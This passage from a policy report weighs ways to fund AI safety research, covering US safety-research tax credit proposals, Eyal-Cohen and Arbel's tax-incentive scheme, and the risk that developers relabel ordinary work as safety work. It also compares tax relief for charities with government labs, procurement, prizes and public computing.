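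Axios reported in March 2025 that the group would ask Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, a large tax and spending bill. Congress passed the bill in July without the credit. The law again let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, but it did not treat safety research differently from other research.

Members of Congress have since proposed other AI tax credits, mostly for training. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (BillTrack50, 2026) would offer employers a credit for 30 per cent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee. A broad AI bill from Rep. Lieu (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) includes a credit, which American Action Forum puts at 50 per cent, for teaching employees about cybersecurity. No bill containing the safety research credit seems to have advanced.

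### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's wider case

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, propose using the tax system much more broadly. They start from the claim that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The companies keep the rewards of more powerful systems but share the worst risks with everybody else. Ordinary regulation could correct this imbalance, but American politicians reject it because they think it would slow US companies and not Chinese ones. A tax incentive avoids that objection because it makes safety research more profitable without making other research less so.

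Eyal and Arbel propose a special credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to reclaim tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Their 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The customer incentive resembles tax credits for efficient appliances. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) imagines a business that gets back 10 per cent of what it pays for a certified AI service. Foreign developers would then have a reason to seek certification too.

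Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs later won approval. But the Act also gave each successful drug seven years without direct competition, so companies had a protected product to sell. A published proof about AI oversight doesn't give a company such a product. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, also contrasts AI safety with medicine, where regulators decide whether a treatment works. In the draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed starting with broad types of spending that an auditor can check and refining them later, arguing that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

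### Who would gain, and for what work

Most of the money from either credit would go to large developers. Haykel describes his group's version as a credit for developers of frontier models, so the example lab would probably not qualify, even though it is a company. He defends this focus by arguing that large developers have the money, the expertise and the access to the most advanced systems. Arbel adds that drug companies weren't short of money either, but the orphan drug credit changed where they spent additional money. He argues that a safety credit could similarly influence how a research director assigns teams and chips. He cites OpenAI, which promised 20 per cent of its computing to a safety team and, by his account, gave it 1 to 2 per cent.

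This is a good reply for close decisions, which are the ones research credits mostly affect. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a model of the race to build general AI. In that model, giving firms more resources improves safety only in some markets, mainly those with few competitors. A credit tied to safety spending should do better than money without conditions, but if it pays for research a developer had already planned, the developer can spend the savings on developing AI faster.

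Developers could also relabel ordinary work as safety research. A company that moved $100m of routine security and reliability engineering into the eight areas would gain $25m from a true credit. Arbel proposes audits and independent attestation, and argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But relabelling doesn't need an elaborate scheme. The Chinese companies did it by moving administrative costs into research. Publication helps by giving outsiders something to check, although a company can publish a paper about almost anything. According to a machine-written summary of the draft on Arbel's website, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the IRS could rely on its experience with research claims, detailed records and industry benchmarks. But that experience is in deciding whether work is research, which is little help in judging whether research makes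 AI safer.

Genuine safety research can also advance capabilities. Training language models on human ratings was partly a safety idea, but it helped turn them into products that millions of people use. Arbel replies that developers already have every incentive to improve capabilities, so the small extra incentive from a safety credit hardly matters. He is probably right about the credit's effect on total capability spending, but the government would still be paying for a commercial benefit that the developer could have funded on its own. The overlap also matters for policy because, in the cases tested with Gan's model, fixing a rule for safety computing in advance has little downside unless safety work speeds up capabilities.

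Neither proposal gives non-profits a credit. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would instead spend the money recovered from unsafe developers on public safety work, which in the draft included independent research. A charity could not count on this money, because none would come in during a year when every developer met the standards. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, and IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* lists safety research among several causes that an AI tax could support. Such a tax would bring in money every year. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI taxes raise problems of measurement, of who really pays, and of activity moving elsewhere. Even with a well-designed tax, somebody would still have to choose which grants to make.

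### Tax relief that a charity could use

Governments already have two ways to give tax relief to organisations that pay no tax on profits. One, used in Belgium, is to let employers keep part of the income tax they withhold from researchers' pay. Universities, recognised scientific institutions and some companies there may keep 80 per cent of it, and the researchers still get credit for the full amount. A small charity would first have to be recognised as a scientific institution.

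The US pays some clean-energy credits directly to tax-exempt organisations. Since 2023, a non-profit hospital that installs eligible solar panels has been able to register with the IRS, file a return and receive the credit in cash, often 30 per cent of the cost. Congress cut back several of the energy credits in 2025 but kept direct payment, which it has never extended to the research credit.

The table shows what each method would give a UK charity with the example lab's staff costs of £550,000, of which £465,000 is salaries. Such a charity cannot claim any of these reliefs today.

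| Relief | Calculation | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian method, with UK income tax | 80% of about £110,600 withheld | About £88,500 |
| Direct payment at the ERIS rate | 26.97% of £550,000 | £148,335 |
| Direct payment at the proposed 25% | 25% of £550,000 | £137,500 |
| Direct payment of the US research credit | 10% of £465,000 | £46,500 |

Direct payment at the ERIS rate is worth more, and it could also cover the £200,000 of computing, bringing the total to £202,275. The payroll relief, however, would leave the charity with about £7,400 more each month, starting on payday, so it would never need to borrow against a claim. Belgian income tax is generally higher than British, so a Belgian charity paying similar salaries would keep more.

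Safety groups are a tiny part of non-profit research, so a finance ministry would spend most of a general relief on other work. Suppose universities and charities had £5bn of eligible staff costs, of which £50m was for AI safety. Direct payment at the ERIS rate would cost about £1.35bn, and only £13.5m would reach safety researchers. Limiting the relief to safety would save nearly all of that money, but tax officials would have to decide what counts as safety, as they would under the credits for developers. Core grants would be a simpler way to give safety charities £13.5m.

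### Laboratories, contracts, prizes and computing

Governments can also fund safety research without using the tax system. These alternatives differ mainly in whether someone must measure a result before the government pays.

| Method | Is a measurable result needed? | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | No, because the state pays salaries | Long projects, secret information, testing of leading models |
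| Procurement | Yes, because the buyer must specify what it wants and check it | Monitoring tools and repeated evaluations |
| Prize | Yes, and the funder must define it before anyone starts | Proofs or disproofs of a stated claim |
| Public computing | No, but someone must choose the users | Experiments on models |

A government laboratory can keep people on a hard problem for years without requiring a product. The race model summarised by UChicago Harris supports going further, with a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. In the model, this project gives society a safer route to advanced AI and also makes private competitors more cautious. Both benefits depend on the government accepting a slower pace, which would be hard if ministers thought a rival country was ahead. Staff at a public laboratory are also less free to criticise the government than staff at a charity.

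Procurement can make the government a customer for safety work. Arbel suggests giving developers with strong safety records priority in federal purchasing, quicker security clearances and access to government data. For the example lab, a government contract to monitor AI agents might be worth more than any tax credit, and it would show investors that someone will pay for the work. Procurement would be of little use to the two mathematicians, because no department can specify a theorem that nobody has proved.

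A prize would suit them better if they could afford to wait for it. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Congress.wiki, 2026) includes prize competitions, but mainly to bring useful AI to market. Arbel also wants awards that carry prestige instead of cash, such as a presidential medal for AI safety. He cites a US quality award with no prize money, whose benefits one official study estimated at about 820 times its costs. He also cites a federal safety scheme whose member workplaces have injury rates about half their industry's average. But careful employers are more likely to join such a scheme, so the injury figures don't show how much the recognition reduced injuries.

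Public computing is the easiest of the four to offer to every kind of organisation, because a charity can use a supercomputer as readily as a company. The broad AI bill from Lieu's office would widen access to shared research resources, according to PYMNTS. Free computing could save the example lab up to £200,000 a year, but it would hardly help the mathematicians, who spend most of their budget on salaries.
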